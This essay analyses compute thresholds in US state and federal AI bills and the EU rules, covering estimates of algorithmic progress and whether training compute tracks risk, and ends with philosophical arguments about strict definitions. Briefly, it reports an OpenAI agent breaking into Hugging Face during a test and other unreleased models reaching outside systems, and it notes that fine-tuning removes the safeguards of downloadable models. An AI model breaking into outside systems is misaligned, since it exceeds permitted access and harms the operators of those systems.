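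California's legislators knew that this would leave out some risks. In the act's findings, which AGORA reproduces, they acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a more complicated definition. Center for Data Innovation describes a training threshold similar to California's, a floor of $100 million in computing costs, and coverage of distilled models. Distillation trains a new model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of an existing one. In outline, the original definition was:

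(*C* > 10^26 and cost > $100 million) or distilled from such a model

Amendments in March 2026 replaced the cost floor and the distillation clause with California's wording. The amending bill, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and inserts a new one. The change narrows the category immediately by dropping distilled models, but removing the cost floor will widen it once computing is cheap enough for a model to reach the compute threshold for less than the floor.

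Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then uses its answers to train a small model with 10^24 operations. The original New York definition was written to cover the small model. The new definition covers it only if the operations spent on the large model count toward the small model's total. California's wording counts changes that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", but a distilled model is normally a new network rather than a changed version of the old one, so the small model is probably now outside the law.

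Illinois adopted the same definition in SB 315. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the bill as awaiting the governor's signature in the early summer of 2026, and by late August the Center for Data Innovation counted Illinois among three states with such laws enacted or in force. A Utah bill, HB 286, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it died in the state senate after the White House wrote to oppose it.

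### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft they had released in June. The FRONTIER Act defines a foundation model almost exactly as California does, adding only that somebody must make the model available or use it in interstate or foreign commerce, which ties the bill to Congress's constitutional powers. A frontier model is again a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

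The copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on Rep. Lori Trahan's website prints the threshold as "10✖26", which is 260. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives 10^26, so this is plainly a typesetting error.

The bill has not become law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. On 19 November, after the Democrats won the House in the midterm elections, Trahan released a summary of a revised version. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text was still unpublished. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for frontier developers, while the revision would let stricter state laws stand.

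According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce any version that does not pass by early January 2027.

### How to count the operations

The usual estimate for a model's main training run is:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

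*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training text. To predict one token, a model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The training program then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations as the prediction. The total is therefore about six operations per parameter per token.

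Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and published the figures needed for this sum. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and less than two-fifths of the American threshold of 10^26. Meta would have had to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to pass the American threshold. By the same formula, a model with seven billion parameters trained on 2.5 trillion tokens would exceed the executive order's much lower biological threshold of 10^23.

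Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and *N* includes only those. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token would need about 4.7 × 10^24 operations to train on as much text as Llama. It would be below both thresholds, although it is more than twice Llama's size.

A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the length of the run and the fraction of top speed achieved. A run that would take nearly four months at top speed takes about nine and a half months at 40 per cent of top speed, a typical rate for a large run.

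The two methods can give different answers. Some training programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, and a count based on the hardware may include this repeated work, which the formula leaves out. SB 53 does not specify a method. The choice of method would not change the status of a model at 4 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^26 operations, but it could for a model very close to the threshold.

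### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After the main training run, developers now fine-tune the model and often use reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts at problems. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both add the computing for these later stages to that of the main run. If a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the model is a frontier model because the total, 1.1 × 10^26, exceeds the threshold, though neither stage alone does. Later updates to the same model also count, so a model can start below the threshold and cross it after release.

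The 6 × *N* × *D* formula works less well for reinforcement learning. The model may generate many attempts that training hardly uses, and generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, not six. A developer would have to count the operations in each stage separately and add them up, or rely on hardware records. SB 53 also does not mention some uses of computing, such as abandoned experiments or a second model that writes practice problems for the first.

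Adding the compute from all training stages together creates a problem when different companies carry them out. A small firm might download a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tune it for a few thousand dollars. The result seems to be a frontier model, because the original run counts towards its total. SB 53 addresses this by defining a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The small firm does not fit this definition, so it has no obligations under the law.

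The FRONTIER Act is less clear on this point. It covers an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" using the required amount of computing, but does not specify whether that entity must have supplied all the computing itself. Its sponsors probably intend the same rule as California's, since they say they want to spare small companies.

Both texts include developers that have only begun training. Under SB 53, a company that has completed 3 × 10^25 operations of a planned run of 2 × 10^26 is already a frontier developer, even though it does not yet have a frontier model.

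### Who can check the figure

For most models, only the developer can calculate training compute with confidence. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B and count its parameters, but they have to rely on Meta for the number of training tokens. Developers of closed models usually publish neither number, so outsiders have to guess the training compute of the leading closed models of 2026 from clues such as the size of a company's data centres. A cloud company that rented out the chips could make a better estimate if it knew which of its customer's jobs were training and how efficiently they ran.

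California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions by January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider, among other things, whether coverage can be made "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer" and whether developers can find out before training begins that the law will apply to them. Compute does well on the second point because developers can estimate it in advance, but outsiders can't see their plans.

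### Tiers based on the developer

Training a model with more than 10^26 operations triggers only some of the duties in each law. Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report serious safety incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates has more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Legislators raised this figure from $100 million while the bill was in draft.

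The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, and developers in the higher ones keep the duties of those below.

| Tier | Additional test, measured over 36 months with affiliates | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a risk plan; register; undergo a yearly audit |
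| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Accept continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

The June draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million. The bill applies this requirement only to the second tier, so a frontier developer with little or no revenue now has at least the basic duties.

One argument for considering a developer's revenue or spending is that it is fairer to smaller firms. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, says in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that tying coverage to spending on research and development avoids "one-size-fits-all mandates". Revenue and spending are also easier to verify than compute, because companies already record them in accounts that auditors can inspect.

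Given the logic of the texts, I think a better argument is that many of the duties belong to an organisation rather than a model, though this would sound odd in a statute.

SB 53 requires risk plans to cover the security of unreleased models, incident response, internal governance and the company's own use of its models. A company needs one security department, however many models it trains, and needs it before any particular model passes a threshold.

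Regulating by developer could also reduce the dependence on the 10^26 threshold. For example, a law that applied to every company spending more than $1 billion a year on AI development would still cover such a company if better methods let it build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations. None of the American laws and bills described here works this way. Each tests the model's compute first and the developer's size afterwards. Both tests must be met, so the size test can only narrow the group selected by the compute threshold.

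Size is also an imperfect proxy for risk. Under SB 53, a retailer with $600 million in sales that trained one frontier model would be a large frontier developer even if it earned nothing from AI, but a research company with $4 billion from investors and no product to sell would not. The FRONTIER Act's spending test targets companies like the latter, but the bill also requires revenue, so this one would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a risk plan or undergo an audit.

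The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill from July 2026, goes further by counting revenue from the system itself. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system only if its training cost more than $100 million in computing and its operator earned at least $500 million from offering it to others in the previous year. The bill would therefore usually not cover a newly released system at first, however capable it was. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI had not released the model involved, so the model had no revenue to count toward the threshold.

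## Whether training compute tracks what matters for safety

A law that covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations rests on the assumptions that more training compute makes a model more capable and that a more capable model poses a greater risk. The first assumption has good evidence behind it, but the relation between compute and capability keeps shifting as training methods change. The second is weaker because much of what makes a model dangerous or safe lies outside the model.

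### More compute, more capability

Researchers in many areas of AI have found scaling laws, which GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* describes as predictable improvements in performance on the training objective as compute increases. With more compute, developers can train a larger language model on more text, and they can estimate in advance how much better it will predict the next word. The compute used for notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Ho's *Algorithmic progress in language models* concludes that this growth contributed more to the progress of language models over the previous decade than gains in efficiency did.

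Lawmakers care about what a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software, rather than how well it predicts text, and scaling laws of this kind don't show how much compute such a skill requires. The evidence linking compute to useful skills comes from benchmarks, on which models with more training compute tend to score higher. For this reason, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, calls compute a useful proxy for capability. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote with writers from Google DeepMind, estimates that the main training run accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, so a single figure for that run covered nearly all the compute used to train a model.

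### How fast efficiency improves

A developer with better methods or better data needs less compute to reach the same capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* expresses this as "effective compute":

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If a new method makes training four times as efficient, 2.5 × 10^25 operations achieve what used to take 10^26. When efficiency improves by a factor of *g* every year, the compute needed for a fixed capability after *t* years is:

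*C*(*t*) = *C*(0) / *g*^*t*

If training efficiency improves 3 times a year, a capability that would have taken 10^26 operations to reach in 2023 needs only 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, three years later. At 6 times a year, it needs 10^26 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23. Both figures are below the American and European thresholds.

Nobody knows how fast the compute needed for a given performance is falling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates. Epoch AI found that it halves about every eight months, which is a factor of about 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed a factor of about 4, and a study of open models found about 3. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, gives a much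 higher estimate of between 16 and 60. It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less compute than any earlier model.

According to Epoch AI, experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) imply algorithmic progress of about 2.2 times a year at a scale of 10^23 operations, which is at the low end of the estimates. Across the estimates that Epoch AI collected for main training runs, the error bars range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Anson Ho, who reviewed the estimates, gives a best guess of 10 times a year for all training compute, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, and adds that his answer might change from day to day.

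| Basis of the estimate | Gain per year | Operations needed after three years for what 10^26 would have bought |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Amodei's guess | 4 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Best guess in Epoch AI's review | 10 | 1 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, low end | 16 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, high end | 60 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The last row is hard to believe. By the usual formula for training compute, 4.6 × 10^20 operations is enough to train a one-billion-parameter model on about 77 billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards. The highest rates probably don't hold for three years in a row, or at every scale.

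The estimates are poor mainly because the data are poor. Developers often keep their compute figures secret, and models soon score near the maximum on any one benchmark, so researchers fit lines to a handful of points. One line implied a gain of 30,000 times a year. Ho's statistical work assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which he concedes is false. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could make the estimated rate as much as nine times lower. Developers may also train specifically for the benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

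Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. The older figure of about 3 times a year, which MIRI uses for comparison, describes main training runs between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's own figure includes later stages of training and measures how little compute a developer needs to match capabilities that somebody else already has. Catching up is more relevant to a threshold law, because a dangerous capability falls outside the law as soon as one developer can reach it below the threshold, by any method, even if the leading laboratories have become only slightly more efficient.

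Efficiency gains may also depend on the scale of training. In the scaling experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, although this extrapolates the results across about five orders of magnitude. If efficiency gains grow with scale, a developer working far below the threshold benefits less than the annual averages imply, and dangerous capabilities will take longer to reach small models.

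Better training data would have a different effect, because a small developer can use good data too. Ho thinks both explanations, scale and better data, are partly right. He notes that capabilities improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation

A compute threshold can still work when models need less compute to reach a given capability. If every developer became more efficient at the same rate, compute would still rank the models of any given year correctly, and legislators could keep covering the same capabilities by lowering the threshold. Epoch AI makes this point but sees a harder problem in the variety of methods developers now use. These methods add very different amounts of capability per operation, so two models with the same total compute can differ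 greatly in capability.

Reinforcement learning is the clearest case of capabilities rising sharply with relatively little extra training compute. OpenAI's o1 learned to reason at length before answering, and Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built it from GPT-4o with less than 10 per cent more compute. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI thinks the same extra compute would have achieved almost nothing if OpenAI had used it to continue the main training run. Some of the improvement came from letting o1 think for longer when it answers, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of the extra training. R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, went from 10 to 71 per cent on a mathematics contest during reinforcement learning that used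 about a fifth as much compute as its main training run.

California's SB 53 adds up the operations from all stages of training and gives each the same weight. Suppose one developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model to predict text, and another uses 7 × 10^25 on text prediction and 10^25 on reasoning. Both totals are the same and fall below the threshold, but the second model may be far better at solving problems. A more capable model can even have a lower total. According to a September 2025 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on the later training of a smaller model.

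This mismatch may be temporary. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. Once it does, a developer that wants further gains from reasoning training will have to use more operations that count toward the threshold. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 because the methods were new and OpenAI had not yet scaled them up, so it expected GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5.

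Distillation, in which a small "student" model imitates a larger "teacher", is harder to account for by counting operations. The student's capability depends heavily on the compute that went into the teacher, and most rules leave this out of the student's total. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's measured performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. That ratio may not apply to frontier models, because DistilBERT was a small language model from an earlier generation, but Meta also used distillation to make the smaller models in its Llama 4 family.

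Legal counts of training compute can also omit other compute used in development. Developers use models to write training examples for other models, and for Microsoft's phi-4 this took about a quarter as much compute as the main run. The EU counts this compute, but Biden's executive order did not. Reinforcement learning often needs a separate reward model to grade the answers, and the rules generally omit the compute used to build it. Legislators could add these items to the definition, but the more complete total still wouldn't show how much each contributed to capability, a relation Epoch AI considers poorly understood.

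### Compute spent when a model runs

A finished model can also become more capable without any further training. One way is to let it try repeatedly. If a single attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Extra attempts also help only if someone can recognise the successful one, which is easy when the task is to open a locked file and difficult when it is to design a new drug. Within those limits, a user with more money can pay for more attempts and get more out of the same model, with no change in its training compute.

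Longer reasoning and tools work in a similar way. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude models much better programmers by connecting them to files, databases and other software. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 when it can sample and reason at length. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but a reduction of this size would put the model far below every general threshold.

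The use of computing to run models is growing quickly. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Adding the compute spent on running a model to the total counted by law would be a poor remedy. A popular model that answers billions of simple questions would soon exceed any threshold, while a single attempt at a cyberattack that used a great deal of compute would add little to the total. The developer also could not know the total before training.

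### How one line makes both errors

These differences between developers explain how a single threshold can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones at the same time. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of 5 × 10^26, measured by the methods of 2023. Two invented developers train one model each:

| Developer | Training compute | Efficiency gain since 2023 | Effective compute | Dangerous? | Covered at 10^26? |
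|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 3 × 10^25 | 20 | 6 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| Inefficient | 2 × 10^26 | 2 | 4 × 10^26 | No | Yes |

Suppose an efficient developer uses less compute to train a model that should be regulated than an inefficient developer uses to train one that should not. No compute threshold classifies both models correctly, because any threshold either covers both or misses the one that should be regulated. The more developers vary in efficiency, the more models this affects.

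Meanwhile, the number of models above the line is rising. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that there would be about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. "Notable" here means that a model is highly cited, widely used, expensive, historically important or the best at something. The projection combines forecasts of spending, the performance of chips and the number of models that developers release, and it varies widely with the assumptions:

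| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 | Largest hardware cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

The count leaves out models that their developers never announce. It also treats all versions from one main training run as a single model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once. A law that counted each released version separately would cover more models. But few of these models will be near the frontier. The median scenario assumes that the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year, or about 2,000-fold in five years. A model that barely exceeds 10^26 in 2030 would then have less than a thousandth of the compute of the largest.

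The Center for Data Innovation argues from these projections that the law will cover too many models, since lawmakers meant to regulate a handful and will end up regulating a couple of hundred. Whether that is right depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to cover the leading models of the day, because nobody yet understands them, most of the 235 don't belong in it. If it is meant to cover models that can help a novice build a weapon, the number of models alone doesn't show that it covers too many. Better methods will make a model trained with 10^26 operations more capable in 2030 than it would have been in 2023, so if the 2023 model was dangerous enough to regulate, the later one presumably is too. The later model might still pose less risk if defences had improved by then, for instance because banks had used similar models to repair their software. The American statutes combine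 the term "frontier model", which suggests the first purpose, with a fixed compute threshold, which suits the second.

### From capability to risk

Even a perfect measure of capability would miss much of the risk. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are reportedly the same model with different safeguards. If so, they have the same training compute, and any test based only on the underlying model must treat them the same. Yet one product could refuse a request for help breaking into a network while the other gives a useful answer. The risk also depends on who has access. A less restricted version available only to a few vetted security companies may do less harm than a more restricted version open to everyone, if members of the public find ways around the restrictions.

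Making a model available for download also changes the risk. Anyone who has the parameters can run the model without the developer's filters and fine-tune it to stop refusing requests. *Beyond Training* finds that fine-tuning removes safeguards inside a model but that controls on a provider's platform can survive it. A downloaded model runs without those platform controls. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the best downloadable model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, about six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. If that gap persists, the safeguards on a closed model delay public access to a given level of hacking skill by only about half a year.

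The harm people experience can lag behind capability, or not follow it at all. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had suffered cyber incidents since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Safeguards may have worked, or criminals may not yet have learned to use the new models. The polls also cover only a few months and would not detect most attacks on companies or governments. Still, they suggest that rising benchmark scores are a bad way to estimate near-term harm to the public.

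Narrow biological models create the opposite problem, because they may be dangerous despite having little general capability. Some predict how proteins fold or propose new genetic sequences. They can't write an essay or a computer program, but they might help a specialist make a virus more harmful. Models that handle different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute, which Bommasani and colleagues list as a known defect of compute thresholds. A hypothetical protein model with 500 million parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens, would take about 6 × 10^20 operations to train, roughly 170,000 times less than the American threshold. It would also fall below the separate threshold of 10^23 that Biden's executive order set for biological models.

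Lowering the limit enough to cover such a model would also cover many useful research tools. In February 2026, Epoch AI released a database of more than 1,100 biological models in nine categories, and it is unclear how many could contribute to serious harm. Making and spreading a pathogen also takes materials and laboratory skill, which no model provides by itself. For biological models, what a model is designed to do and which organisms appear in its training data are probably better guides to risk than the size of the training run.

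In several incidents in 2026, unreleased models reached outside systems during testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* had argued in January that harm can arise even if a company never offers a model to outsiders, because risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, hardware and the company's own practices. It divides the risks into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction. Of these, capability matters most for misuse. A thief's success depends on the developer's security, and a companion chatbot built on a modest model could foster dependence in millions of people.

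### What belongs to the model

Safety-relevant properties therefore sit in different places, and training compute is informative about only some of them.

| Property | Where it mainly lies | What training compute indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at hacking, biology or persuasion | The model, though tools and extra running time can raise it | A rough guide for general-purpose models; very little for narrow ones |
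| Tendency to deceive or to exceed instructions | The model and the situation it is in | Little |
| Trained refusals | The model, until somebody fine-tunes them away | Nothing |
| Filters, monitoring and identity checks | The system and the company running it | Nothing |
| Access to tools, files and the internet | The system and its user | Nothing |
| Availability for download | The developer's decision | Nothing |
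| Number of users and what they do | Use | Nothing directly |
| Security against theft and control of internal use | The developer's organisation | Nothing directly, although large runs require a well-funded organisation |

Most rows count against compute, but they are not equally important. Skill limits the harm that the other properties can cause. A model that cannot find software vulnerabilities won't help anybody exploit one, even without filters. If it can find them, its safety depends on its filters and the people who control them. Developers can add or remove a safeguard in an afternoon, but it is much harder to remove a skill the model already has. A cautious legislator might therefore define the regulated category by capability and deal with safeguards in the duties, as Biden's order did when it disregarded technical protections in its capability definition. That reasoning justifies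 looking at the model first, and at compute only as far as it predicts the model's skill.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of these objections. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a threshold as a trigger, which identifies models that might have dangerous capabilities so that regulators can require reports and evaluations. A trigger has to identify these models early and at little cost, but it doesn't have to measure their risk.

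Compute is useful for this purpose because developers know it before training and the unit is the same for every company. Despite its objections, Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to appear in the models with the largest compute budgets. The alternatives also have serious problems. Bommasani and colleagues find thresholds based on risk tests or real-world impact promising, but point out that experts haven't agreed on which tests to trust, and that the developer of a downloadable model may not know who uses it. They conclude that compute should not be used alone, and that if lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as an easy-to-apply initial filter. *Beyond Training* similarly calls thresholds necessary but not sufficient.

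Training compute is easy to measure only for those who can see the records of the developer or its cloud provider. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies' billing records would help. Software can already recognise AI training from patterns of power and network use with 95 per cent accuracy, but that result comes from cooperative customers, and nobody has systematically tested the method against a company trying to hide a training run. Counters built into chips would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

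Outsiders sometimes have to estimate a model's training compute from its capabilities, whereas the threshold relies on compute to indicate capability. To find models trained with more than 10^25 operations, Epoch AI searched for any whose benchmark scores matched those of the weakest models it knew to be above that line. Bommasani and colleagues observe that outsiders may be able to repeat a test of a model's capabilities, but that checking its training compute may require monitoring the developer's computing. They also cite an earlier New York law on AI as a warning that a rule can have little effect when companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

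Self-reporting might be tolerable in a first filter if the law then applied a second test to the models the filter caught. In the first section's example of 100 models, the low line covered all 10 dangerous models and 30 harmless ones, which a good second test could release. The high line missed 5 dangerous models, and no second test could find them because nobody would apply it to them. A first filter should therefore be set low, since including harmless models matters less than missing dangerous ones.

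The American threshold, at ten times the European figure, is high for a filter. A very low threshold has a practical drawback, since every model above it needs examining. In May 2025, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 operations. But a regulator could handle many models if the first examination were a short form and a few standard tests.

The larger difficulty is that California, New York and Illinois classify models by training compute alone. A developer cannot remove a model from the category by showing that it is harmless, and a model below the threshold stays outside the category even if tests show that it is dangerous. The EU uses its threshold more like an initial filter. A developer can try to rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, and a scientific panel can alert the regulator to risky models below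 it.

One defense of the state laws is that the duties themselves serve as the closer examination of models above the compute threshold. Publishing information about a new model and reporting serious incidents are fairly light obligations, and a large company's risk plan has to address catastrophic risks in any case. On this view, covering a harmless model adds little burden, and the public learns something from the disclosures. This is a reasonable answer to over-inclusion, but it would be stronger if the heavier duties depended on what the first examination found rather than, as under SB 53, on the developer's revenue.

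The defence does not resolve under-inclusion. A company that has never run or planned a training run above 10^26 operations could distil a highly capable model from someone else's, discover in its own tests that the model is expert at hacking, and release it for download. The company would not be a frontier developer under SB 53's definitions, so the law would not require it to publish those results.

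## Philosophical objections to strict definitions

Some philosophers have argued that many categories cannot be strictly defined, however careful the drafting. If frontier models are such a category, the gaps in the compute threshold could remain even if legislators replaced 10^26 operations with a number that tracks danger better, or with a longer list of required elements. Otherwise, legislators may only have chosen the wrong condition. The philosophers' examples are games, species, cats and gold, and the arguments are easiest to judge on those first.

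### Games

Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses the word "game" in sections 66 and 67 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). An imaginary critic has just complained that he talks about many uses of language without ever stating what makes them all language. Wittgenstein admits this and answers that they have no one thing in common. He then uses games to make the answer believable:

1. If "game" has a strict definition, there are features that every game has.
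2. Every likely feature is missing from some game. Patience has no competition between players. A child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but has few of the other usual features.
3. So "game" has no strict definition.
4. People use the word without difficulty anyway, so a word can be useful without a strict definition.

On this view, a network of overlapping similarities connects games. Wittgenstein calls these similarities family resemblances, because relatives resemble each other in build, eye colour or walk without all sharing any one feature. He also compares a concept to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, even though none runs its whole length.

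Wittgenstein anticipates the objection, which also applies to counting rules, that all games do share something, namely having at least one of the right combinations of features. He replies that this is only playing with words. A long list joined by "or" gives a necessary and sufficient condition, as the rule for small companies does, but it doesn't explain why those combinations belong together and others don't.

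The second premise is the weak one. Wittgenstein tells his readers to look at games, and he rules out features that an onlooker could notice. Suits (1967), in *What Is a Game?*, found a better candidate by asking what players are trying to do. He begins with the idea that players choose inefficient means. Runners go round a track to reach a line they could reach sooner by crossing the grass. But a golfer isn't trying to be inefficient. She wants to get the ball into the hole in as few strokes as possible, and a stroke is by definition a swing of a golf club, so the rules are part of her goal.

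That still doesn't separate games from morality. Suppose a man can prevent a murder only by shooting the murderer, and refuses because he thinks killing is always wrong. He too pursues a goal under a rule that excludes the easiest means, and he isn't playing a game. For Suits, the difference is the reason for accepting the rule. The golfer accepts the rules of golf just because there would be no golf without them. His definition therefore has four conditions. Someone plays a game if and only if:

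- they try to bring about a specific state of affairs, such as a ball being in a hole
- they use only means that certain rules permit
- the rules permit fewer means than would otherwise be available
- they accept this limit solely to make the activity possible

In Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, Hurka calls a later version of this analysis "perfectly persuasive". He illustrates the last condition with a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine. The farmer uses inefficient means, but he would gladly give them up, so he isn't playing a game.

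*On the Concept of a Game* (2011) argues that Suits's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is a difficult case because it is hard to name a goal that the children could reach more efficiently by breaking a rule. *A critique of Suits’s (alleged) counterexample to Wittgenstein’s position on the definability of ‘game’* adds that Wittgenstein opposed only the assumption that every definition must state an essence, not definitions in general.

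Hurka thinks a few counterexamples would matter little if Suits's definition picks out something unified, philosophically interesting and close to what people mean by "game". He uses the definition to explain why skill at games deserves admiration. The rules make success difficult by forbidding the easy route, and he argues that difficult achievements are valuable. This is a good defence of the definition as a tool for explanation, but not as an account of how English speakers use the word. Wittgenstein could accept a definition with that purpose, since in section 69 he allows that people can draw a boundary "for a special purpose", and in section 76 he describes the resulting concept as related to the old one but not the same.

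The argument from games shows that people can use a word competently for centuries without having a strict definition in mind. It does not prove that games have no strict definition, since one good definition would refute that claim.

### Biological species

The argument from species starts from a theory about why no common feature should be expected. David Hull, an American philosopher of biology, published it in 1965. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* sets it out, the reasoning is roughly this:

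1. To define a species strictly by its traits, a biologist needs a trait that every member has for as long as the species exists, and that no member of any other species ever has.
2. Mutation, the reshuffling of genes in reproduction, and chance can remove any trait from some future member. A single member without the trait is enough to show that the trait isn't essential.
3. Related species inherit similar genes from common ancestors, and unrelated species in similar conditions can evolve similar traits. Pandas and primates both have opposable thumbs.
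4. So it is very unlikely that any trait is both universal in a species and unique to it.

Such a trait is unlikely, but evolutionary theory does not rule it out. A combination of traits might do better than a single trait, because it can be unique to a species even if each trait in it also occurs in other species. But every trait that a biologist adds to make the combination unique makes it harder for the combination to cover every member of the species. Suppose that each of ten traits occurs in 99 per cent of a species, and that the traits vary independently. Only about 90 per cent of members (0.99^10) have all ten, so the definition leaves out about a tenth of the species.

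Hull also argued that strict definitions need sharp boundaries, and that one species usually turns into another so gradually that there is no principled place to draw a line. This argument is less convincing, because a strict definition can contain a vague condition, as the English definition of theft does with "dishonestly". Gradual change shows only that a sharp line would be somewhat arbitrary.

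Neither argument applies to chemical elements. An atom is gold if and only if it has 79 protons. Atoms don't vary the way animals do, since a gold atom that loses a proton becomes platinum rather than an unusual atom of gold. Hull's argument therefore applies to populations whose members vary and change, and to other categories only if their members do too.

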